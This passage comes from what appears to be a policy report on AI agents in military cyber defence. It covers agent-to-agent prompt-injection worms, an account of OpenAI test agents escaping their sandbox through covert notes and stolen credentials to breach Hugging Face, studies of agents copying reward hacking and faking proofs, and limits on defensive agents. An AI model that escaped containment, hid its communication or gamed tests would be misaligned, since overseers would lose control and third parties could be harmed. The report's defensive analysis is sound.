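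Separate accounts would help less if a contractor gave a private agent a password. To protect against that, a network needs credentials that are useless when copied, such as keys that work on only one device and expire within minutes. It also needs to restrict which outside sites its computers can contact. An agent on the approved device could still misuse a valid session, but a password it had sent to a website would be much less useful to anyone who found it.

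Least permission means giving an account only the access its task requires. This is easy for an agent that fills in travel forms but much harder for one that sets up servers, because that job needs administrative rights and nobody knows in advance exactly which steps the agent will take. Administrators can grant it extra rights for one task and withdraw them afterwards, but each request takes time, and an agent that stops every few minutes to ask for access loses much of its advantage over a person. Binance now plans to restore need-to-know access, accepting some of that delay.

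Logging slows an agent down the least, but it can prevent harm only if someone reads the logs in time. The Accenture contractor's agent reportedly ran for two months before anyone discovered it. Software can also scan the logs for odd behaviour, which works better if agents have their own accounts, because agents normally behave differently from people.

People also have to be willing to report what they find. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, says an employee who suspects a fake job interview has to admit to job hunting to report it. He recommends promising in advance not to punish such people. After the theft, Binance instead gave serious warnings to seven employees who failed a simulated attack in training, and told them they could lose their jobs if they failed again. The warnings may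 make staff more careful, but they could also make them slower to admit a real mistake. A contractor who has given a banned agent a military password has even more reason to keep quiet.

### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions can stop a harmful one before it takes effect. This works best when requests are rare and easy to judge. Suppose an agent makes 500 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to read properly, which adds up to more than four hours of reading. If one request in 5,000 is harmful, the reviewer will see one about every ten working days, after approving thousands that were fine. Most people would start to skim. GAO's audit found a similar habit among weapon operators, who ignored a warning light that was always red.

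Reviewers also need to understand what they are approving. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems, supervised by American "digital escorts". The escorts had security clearances but often lacked the technical skill to judge the commands they were entering for the engineers. In August, The Washington Times (2025) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ended the use of Chinese technicians, saying it had "exposed the department to unacceptable risk". The escorts checked every step, but their checks probably gave little protection, and much the same would be true of a soldier who approved an agent's network commands without knowing what they do.

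Approval also takes time that defenders may not have. Defense One (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, expects agents that find and patch vulnerabilities without human oversight to become more standard. An attacker could exploit a known flaw overnight, before an official arrived at work to approve the patch. The case for skipping approval is strong for actions that are easy to reverse, such as disconnecting one laptop, and weak for those that aren't, such as deleting records or changing software on a missile. Sorting actions by risk, as Kasneci and Kasneci propose, would also give reviewers fewer requests, so they could read each one properly.

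But the risk of an action isn't always obvious from the request. A request to "connect to a coding tool" looks routine, and a reviewer in the Accenture case might well have approved it. An agent can also split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. Human approval is therefore useful as a last check on a few serious actions, but it is a poor substitute for limiting what the agent can do.

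### Is this just careless handling of passwords?

Much of this risk predates AI agents. Contractors were already exposing military credentials, and The Hacker News reported that about 28 gigabytes of exposed documents, discovered in 2017, included master credentials to a highly protected Pentagon system. Segal similarly argues that the Binance incident relied on familiar methods: tampered software, a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an over-broad permission. He writes that "none of it required a model". In his view, only the involvement of the victim's own AI tool was new, and he calls the incident the first large one on the public record to raise that problem. His company sells a product for detecting suspicious video calls, so he has some interest in publicizing fake interviews, but his list fits Binance's account.

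An ordinary program that holds a password sends data only where a person decided it should, but an agent chooses its own steps and can send the password somewhere no person chose. An attacker can also influence those choices with text. People who would never give a colleague their password now have a good reason to give it to an agent, because the agent can do their work.

A rule against sharing passwords, if enforced, would cover the conduct alleged in the Accenture case, but it would not have been enough at Binance, where the AI tool was the company's own and the excessive access may have been official policy.

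## Can a compromise spread from agent to agent without a human attacker steering it?

The classic self-spreading attack is the computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, without anyone having to pick its victims. But Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that such a worm can exploit only the flaws its author programmed it to use, so patching those flaws stops it.

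An AI agent can pass on a hostile message it has read, break into other systems while pursuing its own task, or copy bad behaviour from other agents. All three have happened without a human directing each step, though mostly in laboratories. Calling them all "AI worms" obscures their different causes, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

### Messages that agents pass on

A prompt injection can include an instruction for an agent to repeat the injected text in whatever it writes next. The injection spreads if a second agent reads that output and follows the instruction.

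Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built the first worm of this kind and named it Morris II, after a 1988 internet worm. They tested it on AI email assistants running three different models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an updated version of the study used 2,000 emails from 20 Enron employees. In one set-up, about one in five messages from a compromised assistant spread the compromise to a new one. The recipient did not have to click on anything, but the assistant had to store incoming mail automatically and consult it later. The experiment showed that such a worm is possible, but the worm did not spread on public email.

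Later in 2024, Lee and Tiwari, in *Prompt Infection*, simulated small towns in which agents chatted in random pairs. Starting from one compromised agent, a hostile message reached every agent in about five turns in a town of 10 and about six in a town of 20. The message spread this way only when the agents' memory systems treated it as important. Otherwise, the number of compromised agents soon fell to zero.

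*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), by Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, is the most useful overview. It examines 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, divides an attack into seven stages, from the first injection to the final harm, and finds at least 21 attacks that went through four or more. The attack spread beyond the point of entry in none of the three cases from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024, and eight of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026.

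That rise is less dramatic than it looks. The numbers are small, and Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, so we can't infer from the proportions how common such attacks are. They also define spread broadly, including cases where an agent misuses its permissions to reach another application on the same device. They classify only two of the eight recent cases as attacks that copied themselves onwards, as a worm does.

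Newer models appear less likely to spread a compromise. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six agents work on a shared coding project and gave one of them an idea to spread. Some ideas were harmless, such as a devotion to whales, which the agents in one run embraced so fully that they started a project to preserve whale sounds. Harmful ideas spread less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not adopt the idea that AI should dominate humans, though Gemini 3 Flash and two open models did. A short warning in the agents' standing instructions stopped nearly all the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

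A hostile message is less reliable than an ordinary worm and needs an agent to read it, but it can spread regardless of the next machine's operating system, and no patch permanently fixes the vulnerability. Brodt and colleagues suggest comparing what an agent reads with what it writes and flagging instructions that appear in both. This takes few resources, but it works only after the first agent has followed the message, and attackers can evade it by rewording their text.

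### Agents that break into other systems

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began with an OpenAI test of how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models were capable of. The agents worked in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Of their 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, so some may have been impossible.

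The agents were trained to be persistent, and they looked for the answers elsewhere. They began leaving each other notes in an internal service that OpenAI had provided for downloading software. They then exploited a flaw in that service to reach the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. One agent found login credentials that users had left public and posted them where the other agents could see them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in separate test runs shared what they learned, ran commands in 41 worker processes on Hugging Face's production servers, and downloaded four private collections of code. No human attacker chose their targets or passed on results.

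Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. "We do not know which model powered the attacker's agents," Hugging Face wrote (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. It discovered its models' link to the attack on 20 July, after an alert about its own network. For four days, neither company knew whose agents these were, and between two armed states that kind of uncertainty could feed a crisis.

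Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several chances to act. Agents were already leaving notes for each other in May. A monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to the evaluation, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked the software service offline. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and within a day agents had found a new way to exchange messages.

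Passwords, tools and reports of what had worked spread from agent to agent. The agents did not copy themselves onto new machines, as a worm usually does, and OpenAI's own test software started each one. But the information they gathered outlasted them. On 19 July, agents running a different model in a separate test found keys left behind by the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access, so shutting down the original agents would not have been enough to contain the compromise.

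OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking "without authorization". It expects criminals and other attackers to build such groups on purpose, and says companies should treat the threat as near-term and likely to be more sophisticated than its own accident. OpenAI has some interest in presenting its failure as a warning to everyone, and it recommends more use of AI for defence, which it sells. Still, its forecast is plausible, because the agents did all this without being asked to attack Hugging Face, and a group instructed to attack would presumably do at least as well.

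Safeguards also matter. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A headquarters using a standard commercial assistant is therefore at less risk than the earlier test suggests, but a military cyber team may not be, because it has reason to ask for models that refuse less.

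The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses the OpenAI case alongside a similar incident at the UK AI Security Institute involving Anthropic's Mythos model, and applies much the same reasoning to both.

Guan and colleagues deliberately combined an AI agent with a worm. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices, and let it run for a week without intervening. Over 15 runs, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8 per cent. The worm used an open model small enough to run on a single graphics processor and hosted it on machines it had already taken over, so no AI company could have cut off its access to the model. Because the worm worked out a new attack for each machine, patching one flaw would not have stopped it, as patching did with WannaCry.

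The researchers had given every machine a common, known weakness, so the 61.8 per cent is weak evidence about a well-maintained network. They also left out features that would help the worm to hide. The result does make postponed maintenance look more dangerous, since it would no longer be safe to leave an old flaw unpatched just because no ordinary worm uses it.

### Behaviour that agents copy

Bad behaviour can also spread without a hostile message or a break-in. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the test and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

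In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could see their teammates' submissions and whether the automatic check had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

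Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. When the honest agents kept silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. When they posted warnings, it reached only 12 per cent. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

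Some agents cheated before any neighbour had, so the planted cheater did not cause all of the cheating. In a separate experiment, merely seeing honest teammates fail led 14 per cent to cheat. In the networks, the cheating stopped when the agents moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 followed the rule. Agents who continued in the same conversation did carry the habit over to a new problem, but most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes.

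Whether agents copied cheats depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. The large networks ran entirely on GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, which copied readily. All the tasks were programming problems with the same kind of fault, so we can't tell how often agents would copy shortcuts in other work, such as checking intelligence reports.

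The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a less artificial case at Google DeepMind, in which one of the agents working on mathematical proofs found a way to fool the automatic checker. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, and agents that went there for good technique found fraudulent proofs instead. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, but the Cooperative AI Foundation notes that agents were unlikely to find a message board there unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced each other.

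Investigators can trace an ordinary worm by searching for copies of it. Vaid's cheating agents each wrote their own code, so a search for repeated text would find nothing. It is better to avoid rewarding the first cheat. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings go out before acceptance, because they helped much less afterwards.

### When spread dies out

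Whether a compromise fizzles out or takes over a network depends mainly on how many others each compromised agent compromises in turn. If each agent has k contacts and compromises each of them with probability p, the average is

R = k × p

If a compromised agent has 8 contacts and a 15 per cent chance of compromising each one, R is 8 × 0.15 = 1.2. One compromised agent leads to 1.2 others on average, those lead to 1.44, and after ten steps the expected total, including the first agent, is about 32 and still growing. If the chance falls to 10 per cent, R is 0.8. Each step then adds fewer compromised agents (0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on), and the expected total never exceeds five. A modest improvement in resistance can therefore greatly reduce the spread if it takes R from just above one to just below.

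In the Morris II test, one message in five compromised a new assistant. At that rate, a compromised assistant that sent five messages would compromise one other on average, which is the threshold above which a compromise keeps spreading. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that four design changes to a six-agent system reduced the success rate of injections from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent. If those rates applied to each of eight contacts, R, the average number of agents that each compromised agent compromises, would fall from 2.5 to 0.34.

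Chance can end an outbreak while only a few agents are compromised. Even at R = 1.2, a compromise that starts with a single agent has roughly a 65 per cent chance of dying out, if each contact is independent and new. An attacker who starts five separate outbreaks would have nearly a 90 per cent chance that at least one takes hold.

Repairing agents also helps. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, modelled agents that meet in random pairs, with one asking a question and the other answering. If c is the share of agents that are compromised, it changes over time as

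dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

Here β is the chance that a compromised questioner compromises the agent that answers, and γ is the chance that a compromised agent recovers in a given round. An agent asks the questions in half the rounds, so at first a compromised agent compromises β/2 others per round. It stays compromised for 1/γ rounds on average, so it compromises R = β/(2γ) others in total. The spread dies out if β is no more than 2γ, the same threshold as before. Without enough recovery, the compromise can spread fast. In a simulation of one million agents that all ran the same model, one hostile image reached nearly all of them within 31 rounds.

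Operators could recover by regularly restarting agents with a clean memory. They would also have to reset the agents' files, because the ideas in the *Mind Viruses* experiments persisted by causing agents to write them down.

Segmentation reduces k. If each agent can reach five others instead of eight, a 15 per cent chance of compromising each one gives an R of 0.75, and the spread dies out even though the models are as easy to fool as before. Segmentation also limits the damage when R stays above one inside a segment, since an outbreak among 50 agents can't reach the other 950 without a link between them. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw this on a small scale, with far fewer agents taking up the first agent's idea when that agent could reach the rest of the team only through one other.

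However, the average can hide the agents most likely to spread a compromise widely. If a compromised agent sends its daily summary to 200 others and has a 1 per cent chance of compromising each, it will compromise two of them on average. It makes sense to put the strictest checks on such agents rather than spread the same effort evenly.

### Would it spread through a military network?

No test of self-spreading attacks among AI agents on a military network appears to be public, so the answer has to be inferred from how military networks differ from laboratory ones. In Gu's simulation, any agent could interact with any other. On a military's divided networks, an unclassified agent shouldn't be able to send anything directly to a secret one, so R should usually be lower if contact between agents is the only difference considered.

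Malicious content can still cross these divisions, though. In 2008 a worm on a USB stick spread through both unclassified and classified American military networks, as William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, revealed two years later. A hostile message could reach a more secret network more easily, inside a report that staff copy there. Every project that pools data for AI, as Maven does, also adds connections that segmentation was supposed to remove.

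Military networks are also more uniform than their many divisions suggest. GenAI.mil and Maven give users across the forces the same few models, so a message that works on one agent has a good chance of working on the next. Uniformity can be an advantage if the model is resistant. In Vaid's experiment, the networks that ran only GPT-5.6 Luna had a lot of copied cheating, while a network that ran only Claude Opus 5.5 would presumably have had none.

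Mixing models hedges between those outcomes. Suppose each agent has eight contacts. One model passes on a certain message 30 per cent of the time, and another never does. If every agent runs the first model, R is 2.4. If half of them run the second, only four of the eight contacts might pass the message on, and R falls to 1.2, which is still above the threshold. Real mixtures would often do worse, since many injections that work on one model also work on others. Limiting which agents can write to which would protect a military more reliably, and it doesn't require knowing in advance which model will fail.

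The worm that Guan and colleagues built would face other obstacles. It used newly published security advisories to exploit three flaws that were not in its model's training data, and it could not have looked up those advisories on an isolated network. It also needed machines with graphics processors to run its model. Few weapons have these processors, but a command that hosts its own AI does. Once inside such a network, the worm might find many old flaws, because the military is slow to patch its weapons.

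## Does AI help defenders more than it exposes them?

AI probably helps defenders more than it exposes them when they use it to find flaws in code, because they can run it outside the command network and add very little to that network's attack surface. The balance is much less clear for AI agents that act on a live network. They could respond faster than any person, but an enemy can attack them too, and the Army has not published results showing how often they are right.

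### Attackers already have AI

Attackers can use AI even if a command network doesn't. The right comparison is therefore between a network that uses AI for defence and one that faces the same AI-equipped attackers with only people and older tools. A headquarters that refuses defensive AI agents avoids the risks they bring, but some attacks may succeed because people are too slow to stop them.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. According to AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage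 campaign* reports that security specialists were sceptical of the figure. The agent's share of the work is also a poor measure of danger, since Anthropic itself said that only a few of the intrusions succeeded and that Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work.

Attackers' routine uses of AI may matter more in total. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in the last three months of 2025 hackers were using AI to be more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software.

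In August 2026, five American agencies warned that attackers are using AI to write programs that attack industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and factory machines (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The flaws they exploit were already known, but AI "dramatically" reduces the skill and time they need. The agencies think the attackers are mainly exploring and preparing for later disruption. Defence companies use the same controllers and could become targets.

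The agencies mainly advise installing patches, taking the controllers off the internet and tightening access to them, none of which requires AI. A military that has not yet done these things would probably gain more from them than from buying a defensive agent.

Ordinary maintenance does less to solve a problem that Lieutenant General Stanton, the Pentagon's cyber defence commander, described at the Billington CyberSecurity Summit in September. Defenders used to concentrate on critical flaws and leave minor ones for later, but Stanton said AI can now combine flaws that seem insignificant into an effective attack, DefenseScoop reported. If a system has 100 minor flaws, three of them can be used in sequence in 970,200 ways (100 × 99 × 98). Nearly all of those sequences are useless, and no human team would work through them, but software can search for the few that work. Stanton also said that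 the number of zero-days, flaws that attackers can use before any fix exists, had grown tenfold.

The Pentagon doesn't have enough staff to meet this with people alone. *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who puts the shortage at 24,000 in a cyber workforce of about 240,000.

This is a good reason to use AI to defend networks, but it doesn't justify every military use of AI. An enemy's ability to find flaws faster is no reason to give a planning staff a chat assistant or let a model rank targets, and the benefits of those uses have to be weighed against their own risks.

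### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year competition to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched about 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced repairs for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, far less than a human specialist would charge.

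Language models have since become better at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that their scores on CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, is the largest public trial on software in everyday use. Selected organisations use the company's Mythos model to search their own products for vulnerabilities, while Anthropic searches open-source software and reports what it finds to the often unpaid developers who maintain it.

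Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the company's count in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number still unpatched tripled because Anthropic reported more than six new flaws for every one that maintainers fixed.

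A critical review by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted even fewer repairs. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), he found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that maintainers had received but not fixed. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German AI news site KIberblick, explains that Anthropic's count of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, even if they never answered the report, while Garrity's 217 includes only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. The larger number is therefore the better measure of how much software has become safer, though it still leaves out repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly to their own products.

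Some of VulnCheck's criticism is hard to dismiss, although the company sells data about vulnerabilities and so competes for the same customers' attention. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports on 34 of the flaws that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic says that 94.2 per cent of its findings are genuine, but KIberblick points out that this figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms have checked, about 17 per cent of the total. Claude also tends to overstate how severe flaws are. In one analysis it rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as critical or high, and maintainers agreed on only 51.3 per cent.

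Too few people can check the findings. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000. KIberblick runs a much smaller search, in which someone checks every finding before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one small project and was reported by the people who run it, but the contrast suggests that a few well-checked reports may improve security more than thousands of unchecked ones.

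AI could also write the repairs, but on harder cases this appears much further from solved than the Cyber Challenge suggests. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair six serious and complex flaws under varied conditions. Few of the patches closed every known way to exploit the flaw without changing what the program did. Some added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Six difficult flaws are not typical of all software, and newer models may do better. But any competition or company that accepts a patch because it passes the tests risks accepting one that doesn't fix the flaw.

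### Can weapons use the repairs?

Weapons take much longer to patch than office computers, which can install a patch overnight, and GAO found programmes that had left known flaws unfixed for years. Suppose AI finds 40 flaws a month in a missile's software and the programme can test repairs for only ten. The backlog would grow by 30 a month, reaching 360 after a year. Testing many repairs together would shorten the queue but make it harder to tell which change had caused a failure.

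Fixing a flaw in shared software can even make a weapon more vulnerable until the weapon receives the fix. Many weapons contain commercial or open-source code. Once a maintainer publishes a fix, attackers can use it to find the flaw, and AI reduces the time this takes. A weapon that is updated only when it returns to a depot may then have a publicly known flaw for months, compared with a few hours for a computer that updates overnight.

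Attackers would also want to steal the list of flaws. If a fighter programme scans the aircraft's software but can't install the repairs for a year, anyone who steals the list during that year has a detailed guide to attacking the aircraft. The programme would have to protect the list, and the AI tool that produced it, at least as carefully as the code.

Even so, knowing about a flaw is usually better than not knowing, because an enemy with AI may find it anyway. A crew can switch off a feature it doesn't need, or the military can block the connection an attacker would use and watch for attempts. These measures don't change the weapon's software, so they can take effect while the repair is still being tested.

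Scanning code for flaws can help most while a weapon is still in development. Changing code costs much less before the final tests than after the weapon has reached the troops, and a contractor can scan each new version as its programmers write it. The military would have to require this in its contracts, since the contractor often holds the source code, the readable form of the program in which flaws are easier to find.

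AI might also shorten the tests. Stanton suggested using digital twins, software copies of a system, to forecast what an agent's changes would do to a network. A programme could likewise try patches on a twin of an aircraft's computers. This could reduce testing on real aircraft, but some would still be needed because a twin reveals only the problems its builders have modelled.

### Proving that code is safe

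Another approach is to write critical code so that certain flaws can't occur. In formal verification, programmers state exactly what a program must do and prove mathematically that the code does it for every possible input. Testing can't establish this because nobody can try every input. A separate program, called a proof checker, confirms each step of the proof.

DARPA tried this on aircraft in a programme called HACMS, which began in 2012. At the start, a red team easily took control of a small quadcopter drone. Researchers then rebuilt its critical software, partly around seL4, a verified core that keeps the programs on one computer separate from each other, and the red team could no longer take over. In 2015 they repeated the test with Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. This time the red team started inside the compartment that ran the camera and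 had six weeks to break out, but it never reached the flight controls.

A language model on board a weapon could run in a compartment like the camera's. An enemy who hijacked the model could still make it give bad advice, but could not use it to reach the flight controls directly. The proof would cover the compartment's isolation but not the model, because nobody knows how to define a good intelligence summary mathematically. Verified code also does not protect against false information from outside, such as a fake navigation signal that the software processes correctly.

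Verification has remained rare because it takes so much labor. The original proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code, although some of that work produced methods that later projects could reuse. The F-35 runs more than eight million lines. Verifying all of them at the same rate would take over 18,000 person-years, so the realistic approach is to verify only the most critical parts, as HACMS did.

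DARPA is trying to reduce the work and expertise such methods require. Its PROVERS programme is developing verification tools that ordinary engineers can use, and its TRACTOR programme aims to automatically translate old C programs into Rust, a language whose rules prevent many common memory-handling errors.

AI may be more dependable at writing proofs that software meets its requirements than at writing patches. A bad patch can pass every test, but a proof checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who or what wrote it. People would still have to check that the stated requirement is the right one. For example, a proof that only the commander's account can release a weapon would not rule out someone else using that account.

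### Agents that watch the network

Scanning and verification deal with flaws before anyone exploits them. The Army also wants AI to detect and respond to intruders already inside, which means giving it access to the live network.

Of the publicly known efforts, Task Force Lexington, Army Cyber Command's small team for building agents, has gone furthest. By August, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, 17 groups of agents were searching the Pentagon's network every day, and other agents had played the attacker in tests. The task force took about 45 days to create and train agents that imitated human work. Lieutenant General Eubank, who heads the command, said it had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, citing the cost of running them and the lack of rules for governing AI. Avoiding these models reduces the Army's dependence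 on a few suppliers. It may also make the agents less capable or easier to mislead than the best commercial models, but the Army has not said which models it uses.

In *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, Ceder (2026) reports Eubank's main claim, that an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. If the work is good, that could make up for much of the staff shortage. However, no figures on its quality are public, and an agent that made mistakes at that speed would be worse than no agent. A governance board decides which tasks an agent may eventually do unsupervised.

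The Army has also used Panoptic Junction, an AI system dating from the Biden administration, to identify possible threats. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said it "does a really good job" at this. According to AFCEA, a military communications association, he now wants to let it act on what it finds. There are no public figures on how many intrusions it has caught or missed, so his praise is hard to assess.

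Project Griffin, the most ambitious of these efforts, aims to build agents that read data from the Army's many network sensors and respond to attacks faster than a person could. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* describes the August request to industry, which covers seven kinds of action, from temporarily blocking traffic at a firewall to patching a vulnerability. Earlier in the year, 15 technology companies helped the Army rehearse a scenario in which an enemy launched thousands of autonomous attacks at once, too many for a human team to respond to one by one.

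The Army received more than 100 proposals. In October it chose Amazon Web Services and the technology company World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). Griffin is therefore evidence of what the Army wants, but it will be some time before anyone knows whether it works.

Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, asked companies for help so that the agents do not "inadvertently increase our attack surface". Tests have shown that a machine can hijack the security agent inspecting it. A Griffin agent would read data partly written by intruders and would have the power to change security settings across the network.

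In April, Eubank said the Army was at a "very nascent stage" of working out how to defend the AI it uses (Axios, *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, 2026). The same month, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, Sutton (2026), told Congress that attackers could compromise AI models at every point in their supply chains. She expected AI to automate cyber work in lower-risk areas. Griffin could go well beyond those areas if its agents eventually patch systems on their own.

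### A thousand wrong responses a day

A defensive agent can also do damage even when no enemy is attacking. Suppose it examines a million harmless events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and mistakes 0.1 per cent of them for attacks. If it acts on every alarm, it will make 1,000 wrong responses a day.

Real attacks are rare by comparison. Suppose ten take place that day and the agent has a 99 per cent chance of detecting each. The share of its responses that are right is

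9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1 per cent

So an agent that correctly classified 99.9 per cent of harmless events and 99 per cent of attacks would still be wrong in about 99 of every 100 cases where it acted. For half of its responses to be right, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1 per cent to about 0.001 per cent.

Requiring two separate signs of an attack can greatly reduce false alarms. If each check has a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and the two err independently, only one harmless event in a million will trigger both. The agent would then make about one wrong response a day and still catch 98 per cent of attacks. But two checks that rely on the same model or sensor will often be wrong together, which makes the real improvement smaller.

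Wrongly blocking one website for ten minutes is a nuisance, but Stanton was worried that an agent could change a setting that nobody understands and cut off the radio of an infantryman under fire. He called that "an unacceptable risk" and said that anyone who didn't know what an agent was doing would not be "unleashing" it on his network.

Griffin's request includes four controls meant to limit this kind of damage. The first is a set of confidence thresholds, which administrators can adjust and which determine how strong a response the agent may make. A simple calculation shows why different actions need different thresholds. If p is the probability that an event is an attack, L is the harm from ignoring a real attack and C is the harm from responding to a false one, then responding does less expected harm when

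p > C / (C + L)

If ignoring a real attack would be nine times as harmful as responding to a false alarm, the agent should act whenever the probability that the attack is real is above 10 per cent. That threshold rises to 90 per cent if the needless response would be nine times as harmful, as it might be if it cut off troops in a firefight. The same alarm could therefore justify blocking a website but not disconnecting a brigade from the network.

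The formula works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent that reports 95 per cent confidence but is right half the time will pass a threshold it should have failed. Administrators would need to check the agent's confidence against past alarms, and an enemy could still behave in ways those alarms don't cover. C also changes by the hour. A setting that is safe to change while a unit is in barracks may be dangerous to change once the unit is in contact with the enemy, and the agent may not detect which situation the unit is in.

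The audit trail has to record every action automatically. The record helps investigators reconstruct what happened and lets administrators correct thresholds that are too low, but it doesn't prevent the first mistake. A master kill switch must be able to stop pending high-level actions within seconds, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and by then some of the actions may already have been carried out.

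The last control is an undo function for commands the agents have triggered. It can restore a firewall setting, but it can't undo the harm done if a call for help never got through. Even the technical damage may be hard to reverse if the action cuts the connection needed to send the correction. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update within hours, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand because they could no longer start normally. No AI agent or attacker was involved. The software did so much damage because it had deep access to so many computers, and a defensive agent would need similar access.

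Even so, human defenders are not always the safer choice. They also raise false alarms and miss intruders for months at a time. When an action is easy to reverse, letting an AI agent respond at once may do less harm than waiting for a person.

### The next few years and after

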